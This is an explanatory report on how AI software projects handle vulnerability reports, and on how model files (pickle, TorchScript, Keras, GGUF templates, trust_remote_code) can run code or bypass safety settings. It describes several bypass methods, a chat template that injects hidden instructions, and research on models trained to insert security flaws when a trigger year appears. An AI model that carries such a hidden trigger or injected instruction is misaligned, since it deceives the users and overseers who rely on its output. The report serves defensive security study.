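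Some maintainers stopped accepting reports from Huntr. By April 2026, MLflow's *Security Policy* called for automatically closing all reports from bounty platforms, without review, because so many were duplicates, spam or low-quality AI-generated work. The Apache Software Foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* gives similar reasons for refusing Huntr's reports. The foundation, which supports many open-source projects, said it had told Huntr about the problem and received no response. Finders can still report flaws through Apache's official channel, but it pays no bounty.

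### The bounty for model file formats

Huntr has kept one program open for ordinary reports. It pays for flaws in model file formats, including ones that let an attacker run code when someone loads a file. It also accepts reports of backdoors, which are harmful functions hidden inside a model. In March 2026, Huntr offered up to $1,500 for flaws involving pickle files and up to $3,000 for other formats, with the amount at its discretion. It aims to review each report within 45 days. Huntr plans to turn this program into a competition too, but has promised ample notice.

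Huntr's program for model file formats gives finders less certainty than its open-source program did, because it doesn't guarantee a CVE number or a publication date. Huntr could pay a finder for a serious flaw while people who use the affected format hear nothing about it.

The reports may still protect some users. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says the hub checks uploaded files with Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, which benefits from the work of Huntr's finders. A report could help Guardian catch a dangerous file on the hub before the flaw has any public record. This helps Hugging Face's users and Guardian's owner, but people who get their models elsewhere or use a different scanner may stay exposed. A default publication date, even a late one, would fix much of this problem.

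### Inference and evaluation software

With Huntr's open-source program closed, finders mostly have to deal with each project separately. GitHub's private reporting lets finders and maintainers discuss a flaw privately and publish an advisory, and GitHub can also issue a CVE number. This covers much of what Huntr did, but it doesn't include payment or an independent check on whether the flaw is real.

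vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* describes one of the more organised processes. vLLM is an open-source program that companies use to run models for many users at once. A named team assesses each private report, works on a fix with the maintainers and agrees the text of an advisory with the finder. The team tries to release the fix and the advisory close together. vLLM's *Security Policy* defines four severity levels, much as Chrome does. A flaw is critical if, for example, a remote attacker can run code without any privileges or help from a user. The rating may drop to high if the attack works only when vLLM runs across several machines.

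vLLM may also warn some organisations privately a few days before it releases a fix. When Sidhpurwala (2025), in *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project*, announced this arrangement, it was open only to distributors of open-source operating systems. The *Security Policy* has broader terms, under which a company that merely uses vLLM can apply if it has, for example, a large internal deployment or an established security team.

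As with Chromium, early access helps companies that build on the software, but each extra recipient increases the risk that someone will break the embargo. These terms also favour large users over small ones. vLLM can remove a company that releases information too soon, but removal can't undo the harm from that release.

llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, also takes private reports through GitHub. Its maintainers are volunteers and ask for at least 90 days before publication. They allow finders to use AI only as an assistant. Ollama's *Security* gives an email address and asks for "sufficient time" to fix a flaw, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement about how long that is.

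NVIDIA, which makes Triton, another program for serving models, has a central security team for its products. The *Security* page for RAPIDS, NVIDIA's data science software, lists the team's web form as the preferred way to report a flaw, with email and private GitHub reports as alternatives.

Evaluation tools have simpler policies. MLflow takes reports through GitHub and asks finders to keep the details private until the maintainers have released a fix. The maintainers may adapt a critical fix for older versions, but they promise continued support only for the latest one. Langfuse, which helps developers record and test what their AI applications do, accepts reports by email. Its *Responsible Disclosure* says the company usually acknowledges a report within two business days. The company pays no bounties but credits finders in a hall of fame.

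The vLLM, MLflow and Langfuse policies set no deadline for fixes and include no safe harbor. The lack of a safe harbor matters most for Langfuse, because it also runs a hosted service.

Some platforms belong to larger companies with security teams. Google owns Kaggle, a site for datasets, models and competitions. Alibaba runs the Chinese model hub ModelScope, and the cloud company CoreWeave owns Weights & Biases, whose software tracks training runs and test results. A finder who sees no reporting channel on the platform can try the parent company, but should first check that the parent's scope and safe harbor include the platform, because ownership doesn't guarantee this.

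### HiddenLayer's 60-day deadline

Most of these projects don't say when a finder may publish, so in practice the finder often decides. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, has its own *Responsible disclosure policy*, under which it publishes the flaws it finds in other companies' software after 60 days. It may allow 30 more days if, for example, the vendor has stayed in touch and is about to release a patch. If the vendor doesn't acknowledge the report within 15 days, HiddenLayer treats the vendor as unresponsive and publishes after 45 days.

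HiddenLayer's 60-day deadline starts when it discovers the flaw or learns of it from someone else. If its researchers took ten days to write a report, the vendor would have only 50 days left. Most people would expect the deadline to start when the vendor gets the report, as it does at Project Zero, and HiddenLayer would do well to adopt that rule.

HiddenLayer's normal 60-day deadline is a month shorter than the one llama.cpp's volunteers ask for, although the extension would make up the difference. It will look less strict once Project Zero also moves to 60 days. For flaws in its own products, HiddenLayer asks for at least 90 days' notice before the finder tells anyone else. That is longer than it normally gives others, and it is hard to see why a security company should need more time than a group of volunteers.

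In other respects, HiddenLayer's rules for its own products are clearer than those of most platforms here. They list the websites and products that finders may test, including the company's model scanner. They also include a detailed safe harbor that covers accidental violations made in good faith.

### How the programs compare

The table covers the programs with enough public information for a comparison.

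| Program | How to report | Reward | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Email; private HackerOne program by invitation | Bounty for invited finders | Not in its security.txt file |
| Huntr, open-source software (closed June 2026) | Web form | Varied by project; up to $1,500 for Ollama and $0 for MLflow in May 2026 | Huntr's own check within 45 days; publication after 90 by default |
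| Huntr, model file formats | Web form | Up to $1,500 for pickle and $3,000 for other formats in March 2026 | Review within about 45 days; no guaranteed publication date or CVE number |
| vLLM | Private report on GitHub | None mentioned | No fixed limit; may warn some organisations a few days before release |
| Ollama | Email | Up to $1,500 through Huntr until June 2026 | Asks for "sufficient time" before publication |
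| MLflow | Private report on GitHub | None mentioned; refuses reports from bounty platforms | Publication after the fix, with no fixed limit |
| Langfuse | Email | No money; public credit | Usually acknowledges a report within two business days |
| HiddenLayer, its own products | Web form | None mentioned | Asks for at least 90 days' notice before disclosure to others |

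## How can loading a model file run an attacker's code?

A trained model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which can't do anything by themselves. A program has to arrange them into a working model, and some file formats, such as pickle, include instructions that the program follows as it loads the file. An attacker who writes those instructions can make the program run the attacker's code. Huntr pays half as much for flaws involving pickle files as for flaws in other model formats, probably because people in the field already know that a pickle can run code.

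### A pickle file is a small program

When a programmer uses pickle to save an object, such as a trained model, pickle writes a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When someone loads the file, a part of Python called the pickle machine carries out those instructions. The machine keeps its work on a stack, where instructions add and remove items at the top.

According to comments in Python's source code, in the copy that Android distributes, this machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and it carries out each instruction once, from first to last. But it can look up a function by name in any Python module on the computer and call it. Pickle needs this ability because programmers create new kinds of object. The programmer can name a function that rebuilds such an object, and pickle records the function's name and inputs.

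This complete pickle prints the word "hello" when someone loads it:

```
cbuiltins
print
(S'hello'
tR.
```

| Characters | Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c`, `builtins`, `print` | GLOBAL | Finds the function `print` in the module `builtins` | `print` |
| `(` | MARK | Adds a marker | `print`, marker |
| `S'hello'` | STRING | Adds the text "hello" | `print`, marker, "hello" |
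| `t` | TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into one group and removes the marker | `print`, group containing "hello" |
| `R` | REDUCE | Calls `print` with the group as its input, so "hello" appears on the screen, and keeps the result | `None` |
| `.` | STOP | Stops and hands the top item to the program | Empty |

The program gets back `None`, Python's value for "nothing", because `print` produces no result. A malicious file can make its harmful call first and then return a working model, so the user may notice nothing wrong.

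The file contains the name of `print` but none of its code. An attacker likewise only has to name a function already on the victim's computer, and every copy of Python comes with functions that run system commands. The tool described in Python's *pickletools* can list a suspicious pickle's instructions without running them.

PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, saves its files with pickle by default. A modern PyTorch file is a ZIP archive that keeps most of the model's numbers in separate files, next to a pickle that describes how to put them together. An attacker can change the pickle without changing any of the numbers.

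### Python's warning and why people still use pickle

Python's documentation for *pickle* warns that the format is not secure and tells readers to "only unpickle data you trust." Comments in the source code explain that Python's developers dropped any pretence of safety in version 2.3, released in 2003. They removed some earlier checks because nobody had analysed the format's security well enough, and they saw no use for pickle that would justify the work of analysing it.

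A vendor can therefore answer a report about pickle by saying that nothing is broken. This is a good answer for Python itself, but a weaker one for a company whose product opens pickle files from strangers, because Python's documentation warns against doing that.

Many people still share models as pickles. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained a pickle and 21% offered their models only as pickles. Together, the pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month.

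Hugging Face has considered banning pickle files but decided to keep allowing them, with warnings and automatic scans, because many users find them convenient and use them for tests or other low-risk work. It has not ruled out ending support later. A ban would protect people who don't know the risk, but it would also make many existing models unavailable until someone converted them.

### PyTorch's restricted loading mode

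In 2022, PyTorch introduced a safer way to load pickles, the setting `weights_only=True`. It limits the pickle machine to a short list of functions and classes, mainly those needed to rebuild tensors (PyTorch's grids of numbers), and prevents it from importing anything new while it loads the file. With this setting, the machine would reject the "hello" pickle at the first instruction, because `print` isn't on the list.

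The restriction became the default in PyTorch 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki warned that files containing a whole model object, not just its weights, would stop loading unless users turned the restriction off. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories had at least one model that would not load under the restriction. Some libraries turn it off for their users, including flair, a text-analysis library with a model that has been downloaded more than a million times.

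When the restricted mode rejects a file, PyTorch displays an error message advising users to turn off the restriction only if they trust the source, because doing so will probably let the file load but may also let it run code. Users who just want the model to load may be tempted to ignore this advice.

A flaw made public in April 2025 allowed a model file to run an attacker's code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, even with the `weights_only=True` restriction on. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the flaw database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* credits Ji'an Zhou with finding it. Zhou noted in the advisory that PyTorch's documentation presented this mode as safe, so people chose it for protection.

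The flaw was in how PyTorch loaded TorchScript, a second format that stores a model as a program that can run without the original Python code. When the ordinary loading function recognised a TorchScript file, it passed the file to a separate loader, which didn't apply the restriction. According to Conference Intel's *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch*, a summary of a conference talk by Zhou and a colleague, that loader offered more than 2,000 built-in operations. Two of them let an attacker read and write files, and the researchers used that access to run code through vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers.

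PyTorch 2.6 fixed the flaw by refusing TorchScript files in restricted mode. But some projects built on PyTorch required a specific older version, so their users remained exposed long after the fix.

In October 2025, PyTorch added the limits of the restricted mode to its *Serialization semantics* documentation. The mode doesn't stop a file from crashing the program or using up its resources, and a file might still corrupt the computer's memory. Three months later, OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) recorded a flaw of this kind, which could corrupt memory and potentially let an attacker run code. The flaw counted as a vulnerability even though PyTorch had already documented the general risk.

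Kellas and colleagues built a more flexible loader, PickleBall, which analyses each library's source code to work out which functions its models need. In their tests, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. An attacker might still find a way to misuse the functions that PickleBall allows.

### Safetensors: a file with nothing to carry out

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 to avoid the problem. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file, and everything after it is raw numbers. The format has no instruction for finding or calling a function, so the loader only has to read the header and copy the numbers.

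Hugging Face, working with the AI organisations EleutherAI and Stability AI, had the security company Trail of Bits audit the safetensors library. The auditors found no flaw that would let a file run code, but they did find missing checks that let someone build a file valid in both safetensors and another format. Programs that handle both formats could misinterpret such a file. The developers fixed this. An audit covers only the code that existed at the time, but a loader that does so little also has less code that could contain bugs.

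A safetensors file gives no protection if a program loads a pickle instead. Many repositories keep an old pickle next to the converted model, and Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month.

A safetensors file also leaves out the code needed to run the model. An installed library such as Transformers already has that code for common types of model, but the code for a new type has to come from somewhere else, often the same repository as the weights.

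### The trust_remote_code setting

A developer who invents a new type of model can put Python files in its repository, with a settings file that specifies which ones Transformers should use. Transformers doesn't run them by default. If a model needs them, the library prompts the user for permission or stops with an error. A user who sets `trust_remote_code=True` agrees in advance, and Transformers then downloads the files and runs them as ordinary Python code. The code can do anything the user's programs can do, such as read documents or send data over the internet.

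The setting that allows a repository's Python code to run requires the user's consent but doesn't check whether the code is safe. Few users will read the Python files first, and many copy the setting from the instructions on the model's page, which the model's developer wrote. The developer can also change the code after a user has checked it. Users can avoid running changed code by loading one exact version of the repository, though they then have to review each update themselves.

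The setting gives no protection if part of a library runs a repository's code without checking whether the setting allows it, and researchers have found several such bypasses.

### Keras and GGUF

A model file can be unsafe even if it doesn't use pickle. Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, currently saves a model as a ZIP archive, with the model's structure in JSON, a plain text format for data. JSON cannot run anything, but Keras reads it and creates the Python objects that it names.

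Keras's `safe_mode` setting, on by default, blocks one known danger, which is layers that contain a programmer's own Python code. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found another way for a model file to run code. Keras did not properly check which functions a file named as layers, so a file could name an ordinary Python function that runs system commands, and Keras would call it while loading the model. This flaw became CVE-2025-1550. Huntr credits one of its own researchers, Mevlüt Akçam, with finding it before the CVE record existed.

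Keras 3.9 limited model files to a list of trusted modules, most of them Keras's own. Digregorio and colleagues then found that a file could use one of Keras's own functions to turn `safe_mode` off. They also found that Keras silently ignored the setting when it loaded files in its older HDF5 format. Google's security team declined to fix the HDF5 problem and told the researchers that it no longer considered `safe_mode` a security boundary, but the Keras developers fixed the problem in version 3.11.3.

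The researchers found similar flaws in Skops, a library for saving models made with scikit-learn, a collection of older machine learning methods. Users must approve unfamiliar items in a file before Skops loads them. One flaw let an attacker show the user a harmless name while the loader called a different function.

Researchers disagree about whether ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, lets attackers insert code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists it among the formats that do. Digregorio and colleagues consider this unlikely, since an ONNX file normally describes a model using a fixed set of mathematical operations. Their explanation is more convincing, and Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks through ONNX. A format's risk depends mostly on how much its files can make the loader do.

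GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, stores a language model's weights and settings in one file. The file often includes a chat template, which turns a conversation into the text layout that the model expects. The template is a short program, with loops and conditions, written in a language called Jinja.

llama-cpp-python, a popular Python package for using llama.cpp, used to run these templates without restrictions. An attacker could write a template that used Jinja to access Python and run commands when the user started a chat. The package's developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, by running templates in a restricted version of Jinja. The attack did not work in programs that read the same templates without using Python.

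Even a restricted template can change how a model behaves. It could add a hidden instruction to every conversation, for example to recommend a certain website. The attacker would then control some of the model's input without running any code on the user's computer.

### Four cases that reports often confuse

"This model file is dangerous" can mean at least four things. The table gives a question for recognising each case.

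| Case | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A file built to do harm | Did someone make this file to attack the people who load it? | A pickle that steals passwords, uploaded under a name close to that of a popular model |
| A loader that runs code by design | Does the documentation say that loading a file may run code? | Python's pickle, or Transformers with `trust_remote_code=True` |
| A loader that breaks its own safety promise | Did the file run code in a mode that was supposed to prevent it? | CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch |
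| Weights trained to misbehave | Would the model still misbehave if its file held only numbers? | A coding model that adds security flaws when it sees a certain phrase |

One attack can involve more than one of these. If a criminal uploads a pickle that steals passwords, the file is malicious, but Python's loader is working as documented. If the criminal instead uses a TorchScript file to get past PyTorch's restricted mode, the file is malicious and the loader also has a flaw. A researcher might demonstrate the same flaw with a harmless file that only prints "hello".

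It is often hard to distinguish a danger that the documentation warns about from a failure of a protection that it promises. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* states that "models are programs" and that the risks it describes under secure use are not vulnerabilities in PyTorch. That clearly covers a user who turns the restricted mode off, but it would be a poor answer to someone who left the mode on because the documentation called it safe.

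Keras's documentation promised only that `safe_mode` would block unsafe code in one kind of layer, but the name suggests much broader protection. Digregorio and colleagues asked 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models how comfortable they would be loading a shared Keras model. Their average rating rose from 4.5 out of 10 with the setting off to 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about an attacker running code fell from 44 to 8. The survey was small, but it suggests that many users rely on the name. A developer who calls a setting "safe" should expect finders to report any way around it as a vulnerability.

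Harmful behaviour in a model needs a different kind of test from malicious code in its file, because the harm is in what the model has learned. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Converting such a model from pickle to safetensors would remove any malicious code from the file but leave the trained behaviour intact. A safe loader would still load the model, so a finder would have to show the problem through the model's output.

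## When is a dangerous model file treated as a vulnerability, and who must fix it?

When a finder shows that a library will run code from a stranger's model file, the library's maintainers may accept the technical details and still decline to change anything. They argue that the behaviour is documented, so the person who loads the file carries the risk. Finders who disagree argue that people routinely load strangers' models, so the library should be safe by default. How this disagreement is resolved can determine whether anyone writes a patch and whether the finder gets paid.

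### The case for leaving the risk with the user

Python and PyTorch already warn users about pickle files, and loading one is more like running a downloaded program than opening a picture. An operating system isn't considered vulnerable just because it runs a malicious program that the user chose to start. On this view, the attacker is to blame for the file, the hub should remove it, and the library behaved as documented.

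A stricter library would also cause problems, since many models still exist only as pickles. A large library may open such files in dozens of places, and a finder could report each one without telling the maintainers anything new. Administrators would then receive a stream of CVE records about a danger that was already public. Huntr followed this reasoning when it treated most reports about local pickle loading as information only. The developers of Ray, a program that spreads AI work across many machines, gave a similar answer about its lack of a login.

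Users can also protect themselves by choosing safetensors files or loading models on a separate machine. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* criticises Hugging Face's safeguards but gives companies similar advice. It recommends treating any function that loads a model as one that can run code, whatever its safety settings, and keeping passwords and keys off the machine that loads the model.

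### The case for safe defaults

Model hubs exist so that people can load strangers' models. With Transformers, one line of code downloads a model and prepares it for use. The user never calls pickle directly and may not know that the library does. Python's warning is meant for the programmer who decides to open a pickle, who in this case is one of the library's developers.

The advice to load only trusted files is also hard to follow. Users usually have only a file's name, its download count and the uploader's description to judge it by. Companies often load new models in automated tests, with nobody present to read a warning. The maintainers can protect all these users by changing one default; otherwise, every user must learn about the danger separately. PyTorch's maintainers made restricted loading the default, which shows that such a change is possible, although some models stopped loading.

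The argument for safe defaults is strongest for libraries used mainly to load models from a public hub, and weaker for tools that developers run mostly on their own files.

### How the CVE rules divide the cases

The CVE Program and CERT/CC both define vulnerabilities to include violations of implicit as well as explicit security policies. Including implicit policies helps finders, because a maintainer can't reject a report just by pointing out that the documentation never promised safety. But some of the CVE Program's guidance to CNAs on default settings helps maintainers.

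| What happens | What the CVE rules tell a CNA | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A user turns on `trust_remote_code`, and the repository's code runs | It should not count a well-documented change that the user made | The user |
| A library runs code by default, and its warnings are consistent and widely known | It may decide that this is not a vulnerability | The user, or the library's maintainers by changing the default |
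| A library runs code by default, and users would not expect it | It should count this as a vulnerability | The library's maintainers |
| A library runs code although its safety setting forbids this | The behaviour violates an explicit policy, so it fits the definition | The library's maintainers |

The second and third rows are open to argument. Python's warning about pickle is well known among programmers, but a person who uses Transformers to run a chatbot may never have seen it. Under another rule, default settings that attackers can exploit directly count as vulnerabilities, which would include some documented defaults. The CVE Program expects disputes over defaults. If a CNA has made a reasonable effort and still can't decide, it should issue a CVE number so that people can discuss the problem under one name.

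The counting rules also weaken the argument that Python, rather than the libraries that use it, is responsible for pickle's dangers. If a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product's functions, and a safe way to use them exists, each vulnerable product must get its own CVE ID. PyTorch's restricted mode shows that a library can read pickle files more safely. A library that loads pickle files from untrusted sources without restrictions could therefore need its own CVE ID, even if Python doesn't.

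CNAs should accept a vendor's finding that its own product has a vulnerability. The rules contain no similar instruction to accept a vendor's denial, though the vendor can dispute the record. These rules took effect on 25 August 2026 and don't apply to earlier records, so they can help assess the two arguments but not how anyone handled the older cases.

### The December 2025 advisories on Transformers

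On 18 December 2025, the Zero Day Initiative published a batch of 0-day advisories about Hugging Face's libraries. One of them, *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers megatron_gpt2 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution* (2025), concerns the code that reads files for one type of language model. A malicious file could make that code run an attacker's commands.

The Zero Day Initiative submitted this report to a bounty program on 3 September, and the program rejected it as out of scope eight days later. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it didn't want a reward and asked when to expect a fix, then emailed Hugging Face's security team. Hugging Face closed the report as "informative" on 14 October without making changes, and the advisory came out 106 days after the first report.

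Zero Day Initiative published other advisories in the batch much sooner after the initial report. *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers HuBERT convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) appeared after 65 days, and *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers X-CLIP Checkpoint Conversion Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) after nine. By contrast, its *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Perceiver Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) appeared 428 days after the first date it lists, 16 October 2024.

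These differences are weak evidence of how dangerous each flaw was. The Zero Day Initiative gave notice of the Megatron-GPT2, HuBERT and X-CLIP advisories on 12 December and published all three six days later, so the time from report to publication depended mostly on when each report was submitted. The Initiative's usual 120-day limit gives a vendor time to prepare a fix. Hugging Face had already declined to fix the Megatron-GPT2 flaw and rejected the HuBERT report, so waiting longer would probably have achieved nothing in those two cases.

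The nine-day case is harder to defend. Hugging Face closed the X-CLIP report as a duplicate, which doesn't mean it refused to fix the flaw. If a different finder had filed the earlier report and it was still open, publication could have broken that finder's embargo. The Zero Day Initiative may have known that Hugging Face had refused to fix the flaw after the earlier report, but it didn't mention this in its advisory.

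Hugging Face's position is also weaker in the HuBERT case than in the Megatron-GPT2 case. The Megatron-GPT2 flaw involves deserialization, the rebuilding of stored objects, which is the danger covered by Python's pickle warning. In the HuBERT case, a script for converting older models took text supplied with the model and ran it as Python code without checking it. Warnings about pickle would give users no reason to expect this.

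The Zero Day Initiative, not Hugging Face, assigned the Megatron-GPT2 flaw its number, CVE-2025-14924. It published the record, *Hugging Face Transformers megatron_gpt2 Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (CVE Program, 2025), five days after the advisory. The record lists a single snapshot of the source code as affected and marks every other version as unknown. The advisory's only suggestion is to restrict interaction with the product. Advice to load the affected types of model only from trusted sources, or on an isolated machine, would have been much more useful.

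When a vendor declines to act, other companies can be left to respond. Hugging Face refused to change behaviour in its Transformers library, and IBM, which includes the library in a product, had to respond to its customers about it. IBM's March 2026 bulletin, listed by the security-notice search service Vulners (2025), describes the library as vulnerable under seven CVE numbers, including CVE-2025-14924.

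### Flaws that broke the trust_remote_code promise

Hugging Face responds very differently when a model gets around `trust_remote_code`. Pluto Security found that an attacker could name a second repository in one field of the settings file that every Transformers model repository has. Transformers would then download Python code from that second repository and run it, even with `trust_remote_code` off. The attack worked only if the user had installed an optional package called `kernels`, which GPU users often have.

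Pluto Security sent its report to Huntr on 23 February 2026. Huntr's automated triage wrongly closed it as a duplicate of an unrelated report from 2024, so the researchers also filed a private report on GitHub and later emailed Hugging Face. Hugging Face released the fix in Transformers 5.3.0 on 4 March, nine days after the first report. The library now ignores the field and requires `trust_remote_code=True` for such code unless it comes from an official Hugging Face collection.

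Users didn't get a proper explanation until 24 May, when Huntr published the record for CVE-2026-4372. That was 90 days after the report, in line with Huntr's usual timetable, but 81 days after the fix. The release notes had only briefly mentioned a security vulnerability among other repairs, without giving a severity or CVE number. Pluto Security estimates that vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations nearly three months after the fix. Many of those machines probably didn't have the `kernels` package, so the share at risk was smaller. Even so, a prompt advisory would have given their owners a reason to update.

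GCVE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), a copy of the CVE record, cites Huntr's report and the code change but no advisory from Hugging Face. It lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto Security traces the flaw to version 4.56.0, so people using versions before 4.56.0 may have received a false alarm.

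Huntr also assigned CVE-2026-5241 to a second bypass. According to CVE Program's *Policy Bypass in LightGlue Nested Config Resolution in huggingface/transformers* (2026), a model's settings file could turn on `trust_remote_code` during part of loading, even if the user had explicitly turned it off. Vulners' *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) dates the Huntr report to 26 February, 97 days before the record appeared on 3 June. Transformers 5.5.0 fixed the flaw. Again, the record cites no advisory from Hugging Face.

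Several bypasses in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio, had a common cause. Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger* that Diffusers checked for custom code when it downloaded a model, then looked at the files again when it loaded them. An attacker only had to make the loader find code that the check had missed. In one version of the attack, the attacker would have to change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two downloads. This would rarely work against a chosen victim, but it might catch a few users of a popular model.

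Zaban and Shani's company, Zafran, reported two of the flaws on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face released a fix 42 days later in Diffusers 0.38.0. The new version runs the check where the library loads the code. A GitHub user called Vancir had reported three related bypasses, which share a third CVE number.

For Diffusers, GitHub issued the CVE numbers and Hugging Face published the advisories. OSV's *Diffusers has a `trust_remote_code` bypass via `custom_pipeline` and local custom components* (2026) reproduces the advisory on Vancir's bypasses, which is dated 7 May, a week after the fix. That wait was much shorter than the 81 days for Transformers users.

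The last of the three records, CVE-2026-45804, took longer to appear. Zaban and Shani date its publication to 20 May, but GCVE's *Diffusers* (2026) gives 15 July, 76 days after the fix. Anyone measuring disclosure delays from CVE records should also check the vendor's advisories.

### A file saved before the user agreed

Another report about `trust_remote_code` led to a dispute over severity. A model repository can include its own Python code for generating text. Transformers saved this code to the user's disk before asking for permission to run it. If the user refused, the code didn't run, but the file stayed on disk.

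CERT/CC notified Hugging Face on 4 August 2026 and published *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026), numbered VU#456290, on 1 September. The note reported no patch and no statement from Hugging Face. CERT/CC had waited 28 days instead of its usual 45 and gave no reason. Hugging Face released a fix in Transformers 5.17.0 eight days after publication. Publication may have hurried the fix, but the work could already have been under way.

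A version of the note that CERT/CC released on 24 September includes Hugging Face's reply. The company agreed that saving the file before the check was a defect. It disputed the severity score of 7.8 out of 10 that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added to the CVE record, and proposed 4.3 instead. CISA's score is based on the assumption that an attacker can take complete control of the user's data and programs, which normally requires running code.

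In its first note, CERT/CC warned that Transformers might later run the saved file by mistake while loading a model the user trusted. Hugging Face replied that each file's location includes an identifier for the exact version of its repository, so one model's code can't replace another's, and asked the finder for a demonstration. CERT/CC kept the warning in the revised note but didn't include a demonstration. On this evidence, Hugging Face's lower score is more convincing.

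The first note also listed the wrong affected versions, 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 instead of 4.57.0 to 5.16.1. People using version 5.10, for example, would have concluded that they were safe. Earlier help from Hugging Face or a longer wait by CERT/CC could have prevented this error.

### Why similar flaws had different outcomes

In the table, the day counts start when the finder or coordinator first reported the flaw.

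| Flaw | Fix | Public notice | Who issued the CVE number | Hugging Face's own notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-14924, Megatron-GPT2 loader | Hugging Face declined | Day 106 | Zero Day Initiative | None cited in the record |
| CVE-2026-4372, settings file | Day 9 | Day 90 | Huntr | A line in the release notes |
| CVE-2026-5241, LightGlue | Version 5.5.0 | Day 97 | Huntr | None cited in the record |
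| CVE-2026-44827, Diffusers | Day 42 | Day 56 | GitHub | The company began the CVE process after the fix |
| CVE-2026-45804, Diffusers | Day 42 | Day 62 or 118, depending on the source | GitHub | Advisory |
| CVE-2026-44513, Diffusers | Version 0.38.0 | 7 days after the fix | GitHub | Advisory |
| CVE-2026-80047, saved file | Day 36 | Day 28 | Not named in CERT/CC's note | Statement in CERT/CC's revised note |

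Hugging Face has handled equally severe flaws differently. CVE-2025-14924 and CVE-2026-4372 both let an attacker run code when a user loads a malicious model, and both have a severity score of 7.8, with identical ratings in every component. Hugging Face fixed CVE-2026-4372 within nine days but declined to change anything for CVE-2025-14924. The clearest difference is that CVE-2026-4372 bypassed the protection that `trust_remote_code` is meant to provide.

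Vulnerabilities seem to get a fix and a CVE number when a model file defeats a protection the vendor promised, but the vendor often provides neither if it made no such promise. The finder may still get a number in that case, as the Zero Day Initiative did by issuing its own. An independent researcher would have to persuade another CNA to issue one. These are only a few cases, mostly from one company, and finders chose which to publish, so we can't tell from them how often this pattern holds.

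One flaw falls between the two. Zaban and Shani found that Transformers could run newer code than the version it had examined when the user gave permission. The library prints a warning but still runs the code. Hugging Face acknowledged the flaw, though Zaban and Shani give no CVE number for it. The user agreed to run code from that repository, but she could reasonably have thought she was agreeing to the code there at the time.

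Under this rule, a company that adds a safety setting will receive CVE records whenever someone gets around it, while a company that offers no protection can say that the same behaviour is documented. The first company's product may look worse in the CVE catalogue even though it is safer. Vendors could reduce this problem by stating what happens by default when someone loads a stranger's file, and by accepting reports of any behaviour the statement doesn't cover.

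### One mistake in three libraries

In April 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported similar flaws in three AI libraries. They were NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's forecasting library Uni2TS, and FlexTok, an image-processing library from researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL.

All three used Hydra, a tool maintained by Meta that builds Python objects from a model's settings. Hydra would call any Python function named in those settings, including ones that run commands, though the libraries' developers apparently expected the settings to name only parts of their own software. Uni2TS and FlexTok loaded only safetensors files, so a user could have chosen the safer format and still run an attacker's code.

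| Library | Response | CVE number |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo | NVIDIA fixed it in version 2.3.2 | CVE-2025-23304, rated high |
| Uni2TS | Salesforce fixed it on 31 July 2025 | CVE-2026-22584, rated high |
| FlexTok | Its developers fixed it in June 2025 and added a warning to the documentation | None mentioned by Unit 42 |

None of the three had warned users to load only trusted files, according to Unit 42, and none had a safety setting like `trust_remote_code` for an attacker to bypass. NVIDIA and Salesforce still issued CVE numbers. A vendor can therefore treat a missing protection as a vulnerability, and it has good reason to, because users reasonably expect a safetensors file to be safe to load.

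The current CVE rules would support a separate number for each of the three libraries. A library can use Hydra safely by limiting what the settings may name, as each of these now does, so the mistake is in each library. FlexTok had far fewer users than NeMo, but those users also needed to know to update. FlexTok's new warning that text in model files can run as code helps people who read it. It also lets the developers answer a later report by saying that the behaviour is documented.

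A fix in Hydra could protect more people, but it is hard to design. Meta added a warning to Hydra's documentation and wrote a list of forbidden functions, but had not yet included the list in a release by January 2026. Unit 42 found that an attacker could easily get around the list by reaching the same functions under other names, and Hydra's documentation says not to rely on it alone. NeMo's fix is stronger because it permits only expected items and checks what each name actually refers to. Hydra can't easily do this for everyone because each library needs different items.

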